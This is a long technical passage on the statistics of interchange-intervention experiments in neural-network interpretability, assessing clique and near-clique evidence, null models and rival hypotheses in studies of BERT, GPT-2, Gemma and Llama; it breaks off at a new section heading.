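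For each variable, Geiger and colleagues tried dozens of sites, ran a million swaps per site on 1,000 inputs that the network got right, and reported the largest clique with an impactful edge. For the object noun phrase, that clique contained 383 inputs (38.3%) in BERT and seven (0.7%) in the LSTM. For the other 12 variables, it contained between 5.5% and 21.4% of the inputs in BERT and at most 2.5% in the LSTM.

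The LSTM result is useful because it shows that the dataset and the search do not automatically produce large cliques. But it can't replace a null model. The two networks differ in design, pretraining and accuracy, so we can't use the LSTM's seven inputs to estimate how large a clique BERT would give if the hypothesis were false. The 2021 paper also makes no comparison with a random graph. The case for the 38.3% therefore depends on comparisons with the LSTM and with rival hypotheses.

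### How close the rivals came

Geiger and colleagues tested 22 altered versions of the object noun phrase hypothesis. Each one either dropped one or two of the four words from the variable or added a word from elsewhere in the sentences. These are some of the results:

| Change to the variable | Largest clique in BERT |
|---|---|
| none | 38.3% |
| add the first sentence's subject noun | 37.2% |
| add the first sentence's verb | 35.6% |
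| add the second sentence's negation | 34.4% |
| drop one noun | 31.9% or 33.8% |
| drop one noun and one adjective | 31.6% to 32.2% |
| drop one adjective | 15.7% or 15.8% |
| drop both nouns | 14.1% |
| drop both adjectives | 8.8% |

None of the rival hypotheses matched the original, and Geiger and colleagues saw this as further support for it. The gap is convincing for the weakest rivals. A hypothesis that leaves out both adjectives fits fewer than a quarter as many inputs as the original does, so the adjectives clearly matter.

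The leading hypothesis has a largest consistent set of 383 inputs, only 11 more than its nearest rival's 372. Ten of the 22 rivals reached at least 30%. If 38.3% of all possible inputs belonged to one large consistent set, the number of them in a random sample of 1,000 would vary with a standard deviation of roughly 15. Testing both hypotheses on the same inputs would cancel some of this variation, but the paper gives no margin of error for the difference, and a lead of 11 inputs is too small to accept without one.

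Rival hypotheses can come this close because they make many of the same predictions. If the variable also includes the subject noun, a swap replaces that noun in the algorithm too. This often leaves the answer unchanged, so both hypotheses predict the same output. If two hypotheses agree on every swap within a set, the set is a clique for both or for neither.

Geiger and colleagues chose the object noun phrase for this comparison because it already had the largest clique of the 13 variables, so it had an advantage. Coming first out of 23 would give a p-value of 1 in 23, or about 4%, only if each hypothesis had been equally likely to come first.

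The table also shows a pattern that the paper doesn't explain. Dropping one adjective cuts the clique to about 16%, but dropping the same adjective together with a noun cuts it only to about 32%. This happens for all four combinations. A bigger departure from the original can double the clique size, so clique size is at best a rough measure of how nearly right a hypothesis is.

Clique size also doesn't reflect how much of the computation a hypothesis describes. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and tested several hypotheses about the order of the additions. One was that a layer holds the final sum. They call this the trivial model, because it leaves the computation a black box. It had a perfect success rate at every layer, even in early layers where the three numbers were still separate. The site was large, with 256 directions drawn from all the tokens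 in the layer, so a swap could carry over everything that determined the source's answer. With perfect success, all 1,000 possible inputs form a single clique with plenty of impactful edges, so no hypothesis about intermediate steps could have a larger clique.

### What one impactful edge guarantees

The requirement of one impactful edge rules out sites that have no effect at all. How much more it achieves depends on the task.

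If a MoNLI clique contains both word relations, each input with one relation has an impactful edge to every input with the other. A clique of 98 must therefore have at least 97 impactful edges, and it can have up to 2,401 out of 4,753. But all 97 could depend on one input. In the five-input example, the clique of *taxi*, *sitars*, *plants* and *flowers* has three impactful edges, all involving *plants*. Without *plants*, the other three inputs would form a clique even at an inert site.

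The requirement is weaker when many swaps should have no effect. Suppose the correct answer is "(a and b) or c", where *a*, *b* and *c* are each true half the time, and the hypothesis is that a site carries the value of "a and b". Suppose also that the site is inert for all but one of 1,000 inputs, and that this input's own answer is "false". When that input is the base, swaps work exactly as predicted.

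The 500 inputs where *c* is true form a clique, since their answer is "true" whatever happens at the site. The one responsive input can join them, making a clique of 501. About 125 of its 125,250 edges are impactful, so it meets the 2021 requirement. It is larger than BERT's clique of 383, even though the site affects only one base input in a thousand.

The 2020 algorithm would have been stricter here. With α = 1, it would remove every input without a causal edge and return a clique of 126. With any higher α, it would return nothing. (This example is a construction to test the rule, and no study has reported a site like it.)

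Besides the size of the clique, it would be better to also report how many of its edges are impactful and how many of its members those edges involve. Neither study gave these two numbers. The 2021 result guarantees only that at least one of the 73,153 edges among the 383 inputs was impactful.

### Choosing the inputs after seeing the results

Every swap within a clique succeeds because the search has removed the inputs that caused failures. The perfect score by itself is therefore not evidence for the hypothesis, and a false hypothesis can get the same score on a large set of inputs if the task is simpler on that set.

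Li and colleagues, for example, trained GPT-2 small on the rule "(*a* and *b*) or *c*", where each letter stands for a comparison between two tokens, such as whether the second and fourth are the same. The network reached 99.7% accuracy. They then tested a deliberately crude hypothesis, that a site in layer 7 holds the final answer, and about 78% of swaps succeeded. When they looked for a set of inputs with almost no failures, they found mostly inputs where *a* and *b* were not both true. On these inputs the answer is the same as *c*, and they confirmed with a separate search that the site carried *c*.

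To work out how large the clique would be in an ideal version of this case, we assume that *a*, *b* and *c* are independent and each true half the time, that the network is always right, and that the site carries only *c*. The network's output after a swap is then "true" if *c* is true in the source or if *a* and *b* are both true in the base. The false hypothesis predicts the source's own answer, which matches the output for 81% of swaps, close to the 78% that Li and colleagues measured.

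The largest clique contains every input where *a* and *b* are not both true, which is 75% of the dataset. Half of these inputs have the answer "true" and half "false", so there are many impactful edges. A false hypothesis therefore gets a clique that covers about twice as large a share of the inputs as the best result for MQNLI. But 43% of the swaps that involve at least one of the remaining inputs fail.

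(The remaining 25% also form a clique, but their answers are all "true", so no swap among them should change anything. Here the requirement of an impactful edge does its job and excludes them.)

The objection is that restricting the inputs can make a wrong hypothesis valid. Within the 75%, "the site holds the final answer" and "the site holds *c*" predict the same result for every swap, so no experiment on those inputs alone can tell them apart. The objection applies whether or not the predictions fail elsewhere, because the first hypothesis is wrong about what the site holds even on the inputs where it predicts correctly.

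Defenders of restricted explanations can reply that many good explanations have conditions. A network might use a shortcut that works on almost all its inputs and fails only on contrived ones. A description of the shortcut would still be worth having, as long as it included the condition. "The site holds the final answer unless *a* and *b* are both true" is less informative than "the site holds *c*", but its predictions are correct when *a* and *b* are not both true.

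Every swap experiment also restricts the range to some extent, because a swap only inserts activations that some real input produces, which are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls a match verified in this way an interchange abstraction, and shows that it amounts to the usual, stricter kind of match with the inputs restricted.

This reply works for a dataset that the researcher fixed in advance, but it is less convincing for a clique, whose members the researcher knows only from the results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that a system implements an algorithm only if it can handle an open-ended range of inputs in the same way, and asks what follows if a variable exists only on the narrow set of inputs used to find it. A rule such as "*a* and *b* are not both true" covers such a range, but a list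 of 98 examples does not. The 13 hyponyms in the MoNLI clique suggest a rule, but Geiger and colleagues did not test whether other examples with the same words also fit.

The problem gets worse if researchers are free to choose how activations translate into variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about the network, an unrestricted translation lets any algorithm match any network on the activations that real inputs produce. The 2020 and 2021 studies left no such freedom because they swapped whole vectors without fitting a translation. Later methods that search for the best directions within a layer allow some of it.

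Stating the condition doesn't show that the hypothesis describes the mechanism correctly. To test this, the researcher can keep the bases inside the clique and take sources from outside it. In the logic example, a source where *a* and *b* are both true but *c* is false has the answer "true". Swapping from this source would make the output "true" if the site held the final answer, but the output is "false" because the site holds *c*. A researcher who ran the full table of swaps already has these results, because the clique search discards inputs but not the data about them.

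## Nearly consistent sets and prediction on new inputs

A swap can fail even when the hypothesis is right. For example, if the network was close to a tie between two answers, a slight difference in the inserted activations can make it choose the wrong one. One such failure removes the edge between the two inputs, so no clique can contain both.

Suppose a hypothesis is correct for all 1,000 inputs in a graph, but accidents like this have removed 1% of the edges at random. Any 100 inputs then lack about 50 of their 4,950 edges on average. Choosing the inputs carefully avoids some of these gaps, but the largest clique will still have at most about 360 members, because the expected number of cliques of any larger size is below one. With a threshold of 98%, all 1,000 inputs together count as a near-clique.

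Graph theorists call a near-clique a quasi-clique. *Dense Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (Balister, Bollobás and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to work on telecommunications data. The definition limits how many edges can be missing but not where. A near-clique of 1,000 inputs could include ten that fail with every other member, because those ten account for just under 2% of the edges. A researcher who reports a near-clique should also check how often each member succeeds with the others.

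### Extracting the groups

Li and colleagues designed their method for success rates that are well above chance but far from perfect. It has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network gets right.
2. Choose a site for the variable. The researcher can swap whole vectors or use distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a rotation of the activations until swaps along a few of the rotated directions give the predicted outputs.
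3. Build the interchangeability graph and extract near-cliques with at least 98% of their edges. The inputs left over form a remainder.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

The search in step 3 runs once from each of the ten inputs with the most edges. Each run repeatedly adds the input that leaves the set with the highest density, and stops when any addition would take the density below 98%. The search keeps the largest of the ten sets, removes its inputs from the graph and starts again, up to a number of sets that the researcher chooses.

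Like the greedy clique search, this search can miss the largest set. Every neighbour of the starting input gives a density of 100%, so the first addition depends only on the order of the list. The search also accepts groups as small as two inputs, so it will find a group in any graph with an edge. Therefore, only the size and content of a group can be evidence, and Li and colleagues give no null distribution for the size.

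Nearly consistent sets would need a null model because greedy searches also find dense sets in random graphs. In *Finding Dense Subgraphs in G(n, 1/2)*, Das Sarma, Deshpande and Kannan (2008) showed that in large graphs where each edge is present with probability one half, a simple greedy algorithm almost always finds a set of 2 log₂ *n* points with a density of at least 95.1%. For 512 inputs, that is a set of 18.

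### A missing variable in the logic task

The first experiment used the logic task with the rule "(*a* and *b*) or *c*", where the near-clique consisted mostly of inputs in which *a* and *b* are not both true. Li and colleagues trained one classifier on the truth values of *a*, *b* and *c*, and another on features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, most of them zero. Both classifiers could predict which group an unseen input belonged to, and their predictions mostly agreed.

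The group depended on "*a* and *b*", so Li and colleagues added that to the hypothesis as a variable. DAS found a nearly perfect site for it in layer 7 and a weaker one in layer 5. Repeating the method at the weaker site produced a group in which *a* was always false, and a separate search found that this site carried *a*. They had started with a hypothesis about the answer alone and ended with the whole rule. They also concluded that the network does not use "(*a* or *c*) and (*b* or *c*)", which always gives the same answers as that rule.

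The group at the layer-5 site is weak evidence by itself. If *a* is false for every input in the group, "*a* and *b*" is false for all of them too, so no swap within the group should change the answer. An inert site would also pass all of these tests. The group was a useful hint about what to look for, but the evidence that the site carries *a* comes from the separate search.

### Entity binding

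The second experiment used prompts that list ten facts of the form "John fills a cup with beer" and end with a question about who filled one of the containers. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google, answers more than 98% of these correctly. The hypothesis is that the network finds the position of the relevant fact in the list, then looks up the person at that position. If the source's question is about the third fact, a swap at the last token should make the network name the person in the base's third fact. A random choice among the ten people would match this prediction one time in ten.

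Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger had already tested this hypothesis on nine models in *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025). With 20 facts in the list, it worked well near the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. Li and colleagues found the same U-shaped curve with ten facts when they swapped the whole vector at layer 15. They then ran the swap on every pair of 512 prompts, and the resulting graph had an edge density of only 24%.

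The near-clique consisted mainly of prompts about the first three facts or the last one. Two classifiers then predicted which unseen prompts would belong to it, with these results among the prompts they selected:

| Information given to the classifier | Success rate | Edge density |
|---|---|---|
| position of the fact in the list | 90% | 81% |
| sparse autoencoder features | 98% | 97% |

The densities are lower because an edge needs two successful swaps. In the first row, 10% of swaps failed and 19% of edges were missing, so nearly all the missing edges had only one failed swap. Neither selection reaches the 98% density that the search required, but the second comes close.

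These results are good evidence that the site carries the position for this part of the dataset. If the four positions are equally common, three quarters of the pairs in the group involve different positions. Swaps between them should change which person the network names, and an inert site would fail them all. The contrast with the rest of the graph is also large. Pairs within the four positions make up 16% of all pairs, and if 81% of them have an edge, the density among the other 84% must be about 13% to give 24% overall. (This calculation assumes that all ten positions are equally common and that the density among unseen prompts also holds in the original graph.)

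### Factual recall

In the third experiment, the model had to name the language people speak in a city. This task comes from *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for methods that try to isolate one fact about something, such as a city's language, from other facts about it, such as its continent. Li and colleagues swapped part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the city's name in layer 14. The directions to swap came from a variant of DAS trained to make swaps carry over the source city's language and leave the answers to other questions unchanged.

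On held-out inputs, only 14.3% of swaps succeeded, and the edge density was about 10%. The search still found two groups, one of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, in each of which about 98% of swaps succeeded. A classifier using sparse autoencoder features predicted the groups with 90% accuracy. Li and colleagues concluded that the chosen directions separate a few major languages but do not represent language in general.

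The groups do not establish even that much. When both cities are English-speaking, the hypothesis predicts that the answer will stay "English". An inert site would therefore connect all the English-speaking cities to each other, and likewise all the Spanish-speaking ones, but fail on every swap between languages. Its edge density would be the chance that two cities share a language. If a quarter of the cities were English-speaking, a sixth were Spanish-speaking and the rest were divided among many other languages, that would be about 10%. An inert site would also fully meet half of the training goal, because it would never change the answers to other questions.

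None of this proves that the site is inert, and training pairs that tested language outnumbered the others by five to one. The swaps between languages could show whether the site is inert. If the network nearly always kept the base city's language in those swaps, the site had little influence on the answer.

The classifier's 90% accuracy also needs a baseline. With a density of about 10%, the two groups together can contain at most about 45% of the inputs, because larger groups would have too many edges. A classifier that always predicted "remainder" would then be right at least about 55% of the time.

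### How far prediction can replace a null model

Li and colleagues use the classifiers to check that a group did not arise by chance in one finite graph, which is part of what a null model is for. If edges appeared at random, the largest near-clique would be an arbitrary collection of inputs, and no classifier could predict which new inputs belonged with them. Accurate prediction therefore rules out random edges as the explanation for the group.

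Predicting the group accurately does not show that the hypothesis explains it. The English-speaking cities would form a group at an inert site too, because activations above a city's name are likely to reflect the language spoken there. The classifier would probably predict that group just as well. To rule out this kind of explanation, a null model needs graphs with such groups built in.

The check could also be more independent. In the logic task, Li and colleagues trained the classifier on 80% of the inputs and tested it on the other 20%, but all the group labels came from a single search of one graph, so the swaps of the test inputs had helped to form the groups. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) describes a stricter check for clusters in ordinary data. The researcher clusters the training data and trains a classifier to predict the clusters, then clusters the test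 data separately and compares the result with the classifier's predictions. For swaps, this would mean building and searching a second graph, which would take about 260,000 more swaps for another 512 inputs.

Even a grouping that passes this check may be a poor description. *Comparing clusterings and numbers of clusters* (2020) gives the example of four distinct clusters arranged in two pairs, where a split into two may be more stable than the correct split into four. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, warn that standard tests for a difference between clusters produce far too many false positives. This happens even if the clusters are defined on one dataset and tested on an independent one. A rule that cuts one continuous cloud of points down the middle will cut a second cloud the same way, and its two halves will also differ.

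The entity-binding groups may be partly the result of this kind of cut. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the network's representation of position becomes gradually less precise towards the middle of the list. If so, any cut-off would give one group with high success and one with low success, on new prompts as well as old ones. The hypothesis would still work better near the ends of the list, but the network need not switch to a different method at the fourth fact.

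Predicting how swaps will turn out on new inputs is a harder test than predicting which group the inputs belong to. The 90% and 98% success rates for entity binding come from tests of this harder kind. But a site can pass such a test without playing the role that the hypothesis gives it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Parasite Features* with a deliberately absurd rule, that a sentence with a masculine subject takes a singular verb and one with a feminine subject takes a plural verb. No competent language model follows this rule, but they trained an alignment under which swaps on held-out sentences turned out as if the model did. The alignment had linked two directions that the model keeps separate, one that distinguishes masculine from feminine subjects and another along which moving makes plural verbs more likely.

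They found a more plausible case in Llama-3.1-8B when testing the hypothesis that a site records whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. Swaps worked well on held-out sums, but deleting the two directions involved lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Networks can sometimes compensate for deleted parts, so this is strong evidence but not proof that the model doesn't normally use those directions. Sutter and colleagues conclude that matching the predicted behaviour is necessary but not sufficient. As Asiaee points out, a better margin of error makes the estimate more reliable but doesn't show that the hypothesis captures the causal structure. The entity-binding experiment avoids this particular problem because it swapped whole vectors and trained no alignment.

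### Combining hypotheses

The inputs left over from a near-clique may fit a different hypothesis. Pîslar and colleagues had already based a method on this idea, using the GPT-2 small model that adds three numbers. Up to layer 4, the network still held the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the hypothesis about the final sum fitted. Between these layers, no hypothesis about a partial sum was right for every input.

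Their solution is a combined causal model, which assigns different inputs to different hypotheses. For example, it might assign some inputs to the hypothesis that the network has already added the first two numbers, and others to the hypothesis that the third number is still separate. Any inputs that fit neither hypothesis go to the black-box trivial model. Pîslar and colleagues call the share of inputs outside the trivial model the strength of the combined hypothesis, though "coverage" is perhaps clearer. The researcher sets a minimum success rate, and raising it usually lowers coverage.

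For each hypothesis, the algorithm sorts the inputs by their number of edges and adds them to a set one at a time, as long as the set's success rate stays above the minimum. It accepts the hypothesis with the largest set, removes that set's inputs and repeats the process with the rest.

The addition-task experiment at layer 7 used all 1,000 possible inputs. Combined models covered more inputs than single hypotheses when the minimum was between 90% and 100%, but had no advantage at 80%.

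The Boolean task used expressions such as "not (not *X* and *Y*)", with 64 possible inputs. At layer 10, with a minimum of 100%, single hypotheses covered at most half the inputs. One combination covered 75% (48 inputs) and another 88% (56 inputs). With a minimum of 80%, every hypothesis covered all the inputs by itself.

Some of this improvement is automatic. The algorithm starts with the best set from any single hypothesis, and later steps can only add to it. The method also checks success only within each part, so swaps between inputs in different parts don't count. If a combined model covers all inputs with two equal parts, about half of all swaps have no effect on its score.

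An inert site, where swaps never change the answer, would do surprisingly well on the Boolean task. The combination with 75% coverage can pair the hypothesis that the site carries *X* with the hypothesis that it carries *X* after any "not" directly in front of it. Under the first hypothesis, a swap should change the answer only if the two inputs have different values of *X* and the rest of the base expression allows *X* to matter. Each condition holds half the time, so an inert site would succeed on about 75% of swaps. The 32 inputs with one value of *X* would form a perfect clique under the first hypothesis. Of the other 32, 16 would form a perfect clique under the second, for a total of 48 of the 64 inputs, or 75%.

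Pîslar and colleagues report the same figures, at most 50% for single hypotheses and 75% for this combination. They do not make this comparison, which follows from the structure of the task. Their sites probably weren't inert, since every hypothesis reached at least 80% success over the full set. The combination with 88% coverage also did better than an inert site could. But 75% coverage with perfect success is not evidence of an effect in this task. The addition task is more demanding, because *X* has ten possible values and an inert site would cover only 10% of the inputs under the hypothesis that it carries *X*.

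The Boolean results also provide little evidence about new inputs. Pîslar and colleagues trained their alignments on 4,096 pairs of inputs, and the 64 inputs form only 64 × 64 = 4,096 ordered pairs. The coverage figures therefore measure how well the hypotheses fit inputs that the training had almost certainly used.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues took the idea of combining hypotheses further and tested the result on held-out data. Their model of entity binding does not assign each input to a single hypothesis. Instead, three mechanisms contribute to every answer:

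- one looks up the position of the fact, with less precision in the middle of the list;
- one looks up the person linked to the item in the question;
- one follows a direct pointer to the answer.

They designed swaps in which each mechanism favoured a different answer, and averaged the network's responses for each of the 8,000 combinations of three positions in a list of 20. They fitted the model to 70% of these combinations and tested it on half of the rest. The model has 44 parameters, too few to memorise 5,600 training cases. Its predictions scored 0.95 on average, on a scale where 1 means that its probability for every answer matches the network's.

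The simple hypothesis, which used position alone, scored 0.44. This was worse than the 0.50 scored by giving every answer the same probability without using the input.

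## Comparing clique size with a graph of independent random edges

Even a random graph contains some cliques, and they get larger as the graph gets denser. A clique of 98 inputs is therefore evidence only if a random graph would be unlikely to contain one that large. In 2020 Geiger and colleagues made this comparison using the simplest null model available, the independent-edge null, or Erdős–Rényi random graph. In this model, every possible edge is present with the same probability, *p*, independently of the others.

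### Counting the cliques that chance would produce

A set of *k* inputs has *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. With independent edges, the probability that every pair has an edge, making the set a clique, is *p* multiplied by itself once for each pair. To get the expected number of cliques in a graph of *n* inputs, we multiply that probability by the number of possible sets:

E(*n*, *k*) = C(*n*, *k*) · *p*^(*k*(*k* − 1)/2)

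Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* inputs from *n*. Many of these sets overlap, so whether one is a clique affects the chances that others are, but this doesn't change the expected number of cliques. For example, five inputs contain five sets of four, each with six pairs, so with *p* = 0.5 the expected number of cliques of four is 5 × 0.5⁶ = 5/64, or about 0.08.

This also means that the probability of at least one clique of four is at most 8%. Each graph that contains such a clique adds at least 1 to the total count, so the average count per graph can't be smaller than the share of graphs that contain one. Bollobás and Erdős (1976), in *Cliques in random graphs*, call this kind of bound "trivial but fairly good".

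The bound holds however the researcher found the clique, because the formula counts every set that a search could have chosen. Choosing the best set after seeing the results therefore needs no further correction. The bound also holds if the clique must contain at least one impactful edge, since the formula already counts such cliques. But the formula applies to a single graph, and doesn't correct for building graphs for several sites or hypotheses and reporting the best.

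### Why the largest clique is so predictable

Once cliques reach a certain size, the expected number falls extremely fast. Going from *k* members to *k* + 1 multiplies it by

(*n* − *k*)/(*k* + 1) · *p*^*k*

The last factor is the probability that a new member has edges to all *k* existing ones. With 2,678 inputs and *p* = 0.5, increasing the clique size from 17 to 18 multiplies the expected number of cliques by about 0.001, reducing it from 575 to 0.65.

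The size of the largest clique is therefore almost determined by *n* and *p*. Griffiths and Mattos (2024) give a modern statement of this result in *Clique packings in random graphs*. Let *k*₀ be the smallest size for which the expected number of cliques is below one. As the graph grows, the probability that its largest clique has either *k*₀ or *k*₀ − 1 members approaches 100%. Bollobás and Erdős credit David Matula with proving earlier, and independently, that the size of the largest clique takes at most two values.

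The bound from the previous section shows why larger cliques are unlikely. It is harder to show that cliques of nearly this size almost always exist. A few unusual graphs with enormous numbers of cliques could produce a high average number of cliques even if most graphs had none. Bollobás and Erdős ruled this out by calculating the variance. If two sets of inputs share several members, they also share some pairs, so fewer edges are needed for both to be cliques. The total effect of these overlaps on the variance is small, so most graphs have close to the average number of cliques and very few have none.

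Their theorem is about graphs that grow without limit, but we can do the same calculation for a fixed size. With 2,678 inputs and *p* = 0.5, the probability that no clique of 17 exists is below 1%, and the probability that a clique of 19 exists is below 0.04%. The largest clique therefore has 17 or 18 members in about 99% of such graphs. (These percentages are calculated from the formulas and do not appear in the papers.)

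Bollobás and Erdős also give an approximate formula for the largest size. With *b* = 1/*p*, it is

2 log_b *n* − 2 log_b log_b *n* + 2 log_b(*e*/2) + 1

For MoNLI with *p* = 0.5, this gives 17.6, which is accurate enough. With *p* = 0.9, it gives about 75, but the expected number of cliques stays above one up to size 84. Graphs from successful swap experiments can be this dense, so calculating the expected number directly is safer.

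A greedy search of a random graph can fall well short of this size. Suppose the search goes through the inputs in random order and keeps each one that has edges to all those already kept. With *p* = 0.5 and *k* inputs kept, it has to examine about 2^*k* more to find the next. Reaching 11 members takes about 2,047 inputs, and a twelfth would take about another 2,048. On a random graph the size of MoNLI, this search would typically stop at 11 or so, although cliques of 17 exist. The search in the 2020 study works differently but also gives only a lower bound, so comparing its result with the true maximum of a random graph makes the test stricter than it needs to be. For a more sensitive test, a researcher can simulate random graphs and run the study's search on each.

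### The 2020 calculation

Geiger and colleagues set *p* to 0.5, the rate at which random outputs would match the predictions for MoNLI. They reported that the expected number of cliques was less than 10⁻⁸ for every size above 20.

We can check this with *k* = 21. There are about 1.7 × 10⁵² ways to choose 21 inputs from 2,678. Each choice has 210 pairs, so it is a clique with probability 2⁻²¹⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶⁴. The expected number of cliques of this size is the product, about 10⁻¹¹, which is well below the reported limit. At *k* = 20 the expected number is about 9 × 10⁻⁸, slightly above the limit, which explains the cut-off. At *k* = 98, the size of the clique that the search found, the expected number is about 10⁻¹²⁵⁰.

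(The formula in the paper's appendix has 2 raised to the power *k*(*k* − 1)/2, without the minus sign. That would give about 10¹¹⁵ cliques of 21 inputs, far more than the number of possible sets. The reported figure agrees with the correct formula, so this is a misprint. The main text of the published version gives the result without the formula.)

Choosing 0.5 made the test stricter than necessary, because an edge requires success in both directions. If the two outputs are independent coin flips, both swaps succeed only a quarter of the time, and the expected number of cliques of 21 falls to about 10⁻⁷⁴. If the two swaps always succeed or fail together, the edge probability is 0.5, which is the highest it can be when each swap succeeds half the time. So 0.5 is a safe choice however the two directions are related.

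A null model in which swaps randomise the output is very easy to reject. MQNLI has three labels, so random outputs would match the prediction a third of the time, and *p* would be at most 1/3. For one of the variables in the 2021 study, the LSTM's largest clique contained 25 of the 1,000 inputs. With random outputs, the expected number of cliques that large is below 10⁻⁹³, so the null model can be rejected even for the LSTM, whose cliques looked small next to BERT's. Many of the LSTM's swaps probably succeeded because the hypothesis predicted no change, which would make the graph much denser than random outputs would.

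### How the density changes the answer

For each edge density, the table below gives the largest clique size at which the null model predicts at least one clique on average with MoNLI's 2,678 inputs. These values are calculated from the formula, not taken from published results.

| Edge density | Largest size with at least one clique expected | Expected number of that size | Expected number one size larger |
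|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 4.2 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 575 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 31 | 1.7 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 84 | 22 | 0.09 |
| 0.916 | 98 | 1.1 | 0.006 |

A clique of 98 is extremely unlikely at a density of 0.5 but unremarkable at 0.916. The transition is abrupt, since the expected number of such cliques is still only about 5 × 10⁻³⁷ at a density of 0.9.

We can turn the question around and ask how dense a random graph would have to be for a clique of a given size to be expected. Here are the answers for some of the cliques in the two studies, again from the formula:

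| Network and dataset | Largest clique found | Density at which chance would give one |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, MoNLI | 98 of 2,678 | 91.6% |
| BERT, MQNLI, object noun phrase | 383 of 1,000 | 99.1% |
| BERT, MQNLI, variable with the smallest clique | 55 of 1,000 | 86.8% |
| LSTM, MQNLI, best of the other variables | 25 of 1,000 | 68.3% |
| LSTM, MQNLI, object noun phrase | 7 of 1,000 | 15.0% |

The LSTM's clique of 25 would be ordinary in a random graph with 68% of its edges present, and that density seems possible if many swaps are not supposed to change the answer. BERT's clique of 383 is much harder to explain this way, because at least 99.1% of the edges would have to be present.

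### Matching the density of the real graph

A researcher can set *p* to the edge density of the real graph instead of guessing it. This changes the result for the five-input graph from the first section, which has seven of its ten possible edges and a clique of four. There are 120 ways to place seven edges among five inputs, and 20 of them contain a clique of four, so the p-value is 17%. It would have been at most 0.1% with *p* = 0.25 and at most 8% with *p* = 0.5. The clique looks like strong evidence against a sparse random graph, but it is not unusual for a random graph with this many edges.

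We can estimate *p* from the graph that we want to test without making the test circular. If the null model is true, all graphs with the same number of edges are equally likely, whatever *p* was. We can therefore compare the real graph only with others that have exactly as many edges, and this comparison doesn't depend on *p*. In these graphs, the presence of one edge makes the others slightly less likely. The expected number of cliques is therefore slightly lower than the formula gives with *p* set to the observed density, so using the formula makes the test conservative.

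Every comparison graph has the same density (average success rate) as the real one, so a high density can't help a hypothesis pass. The test measures only whether the edges are arranged in a way that produces unusually large cliques. This is useful if the researcher wants to know what the clique adds to the average success rate, but because the test doesn't reflect that average, it should be reported alongside the clique size.

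It also means that a true hypothesis can fail the test, so a clique of ordinary size is not evidence against a hypothesis. The earlier hypothesis was correct for all 1,000 inputs, but accidents had removed 1% of the edges at random. Its graph is therefore an independent-edge graph with a density of 99%, like the graphs in the matched null. The test would pass this hypothesis no more often than its false-positive rate allows, even though nearly every swap succeeded.

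We can't complete the test for MoNLI because the 2020 paper doesn't report the edge density. If the density was below about 91.5%, the clique of 98 rejects the matched null at the 5% level. If it was higher, then more than 91.5% of all swaps succeeded, since the success rate can't be lower than the edge density. That would have been a more impressive result than the clique itself, and it would be odd for the paper not to mention it, so the lower density is more likely.

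The same method works for near-cliques. Li and colleagues' entity-binding graph had 512 prompts and a density of 24%. By chance, its largest near-clique at the 98% threshold would have seven or eight members, the same as its largest ordinary clique, because the threshold allows a missing edge only in sets with at least 50 pairs, which requires at least 11 members. The expected number of near-cliques with nine members is 0.0003. Any group large enough to be of interest would therefore be grounds for rejecting the independent-edge null for this graph.

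### What a rejection shows

The independent-edge null assumes that edges are independent and that they all have the same probability. A clique that is too large for the matched null shows that at least one of these assumptions is false. It doesn't show which one, and unequal edge probabilities alone can produce such a clique.

In *Cliques in rank-1 random graphs*, Bogerd, Castro and van der Hofstad (2018) studied a model in which each point has a weight and the probability of an edge is the product of the weights of the two points it joins. Once the weights are fixed, the edges are independent. They proved that the largest clique is still confined to at most two neighbouring sizes, provided no edge probability is too close to one. In dense graphs with a limited range of weights, the largest clique's size depends mainly on the points with the highest weights.

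For swaps, this would mean that some inputs are simply more reliable than others. Suppose that half of the MoNLI inputs are reliable and half are not, with these edge probabilities:

- 93% between two reliable inputs;
- 25% between two unreliable inputs;
- 48% between a reliable input and an unreliable one.

The overall density is about 54%. If all edges had this same probability, the largest clique would have about 19 members. With the unequal probabilities, it has about 98, the size that Geiger and colleagues found. The matched null would put the expected number of such cliques below 10⁻¹¹⁰⁰. (These numbers are an invented example, chosen to reproduce the clique size, and not an estimate for BERT.)

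In this example, chance determines which 98 of the 1,339 reliable inputs form the clique. The graph would contain about 12 cliques of that size on average, and the reliable inputs outside the clique fit the hypothesis about as well as those in it. A researcher would therefore have no reason to look for a shared meaning that sets the 98 apart from the other reliable inputs.

The edges in this example are independent if we know which inputs are reliable, because learning that one edge is present then doesn't change the probability of another. Otherwise, a successful pair suggests that both of its inputs are reliable, which makes their other edges more likely. The variation between inputs that made the average success rate less certain (ζ₁ in the formula for its variance) can therefore also produce large cliques. Researchers rarely know in advance which inputs are reliable, so they can fairly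 describe a rejection as evidence that the edges are not independent.

This is a modest conclusion, because a false hypothesis can also make edges dependent. For example, an inert site on MoNLI has a density of about 50% and a clique of about 1,339 inputs, which would be much stronger evidence against the matched null than BERT's clique of 98 inputs.

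## How each summary behaves when the hypothesis is false in a structured way

A null model with independent random edges is easy to reject because real networks rarely behave that randomly. Even when a hypothesis is false, the site usually behaves systematically. It may carry a different variable, or later layers may not use it at all. The resulting graph can contain very large cliques unrelated to the hypothesis.

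The success rate compares only outputs, not the hypothesis's internal variables, as Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. A site that holds the wrong information therefore passes whenever swapping it produces the predicted outputs on the tested pairs. For simple sites, we can work out exactly when that happens.

### What three wrong sites do on MoNLI

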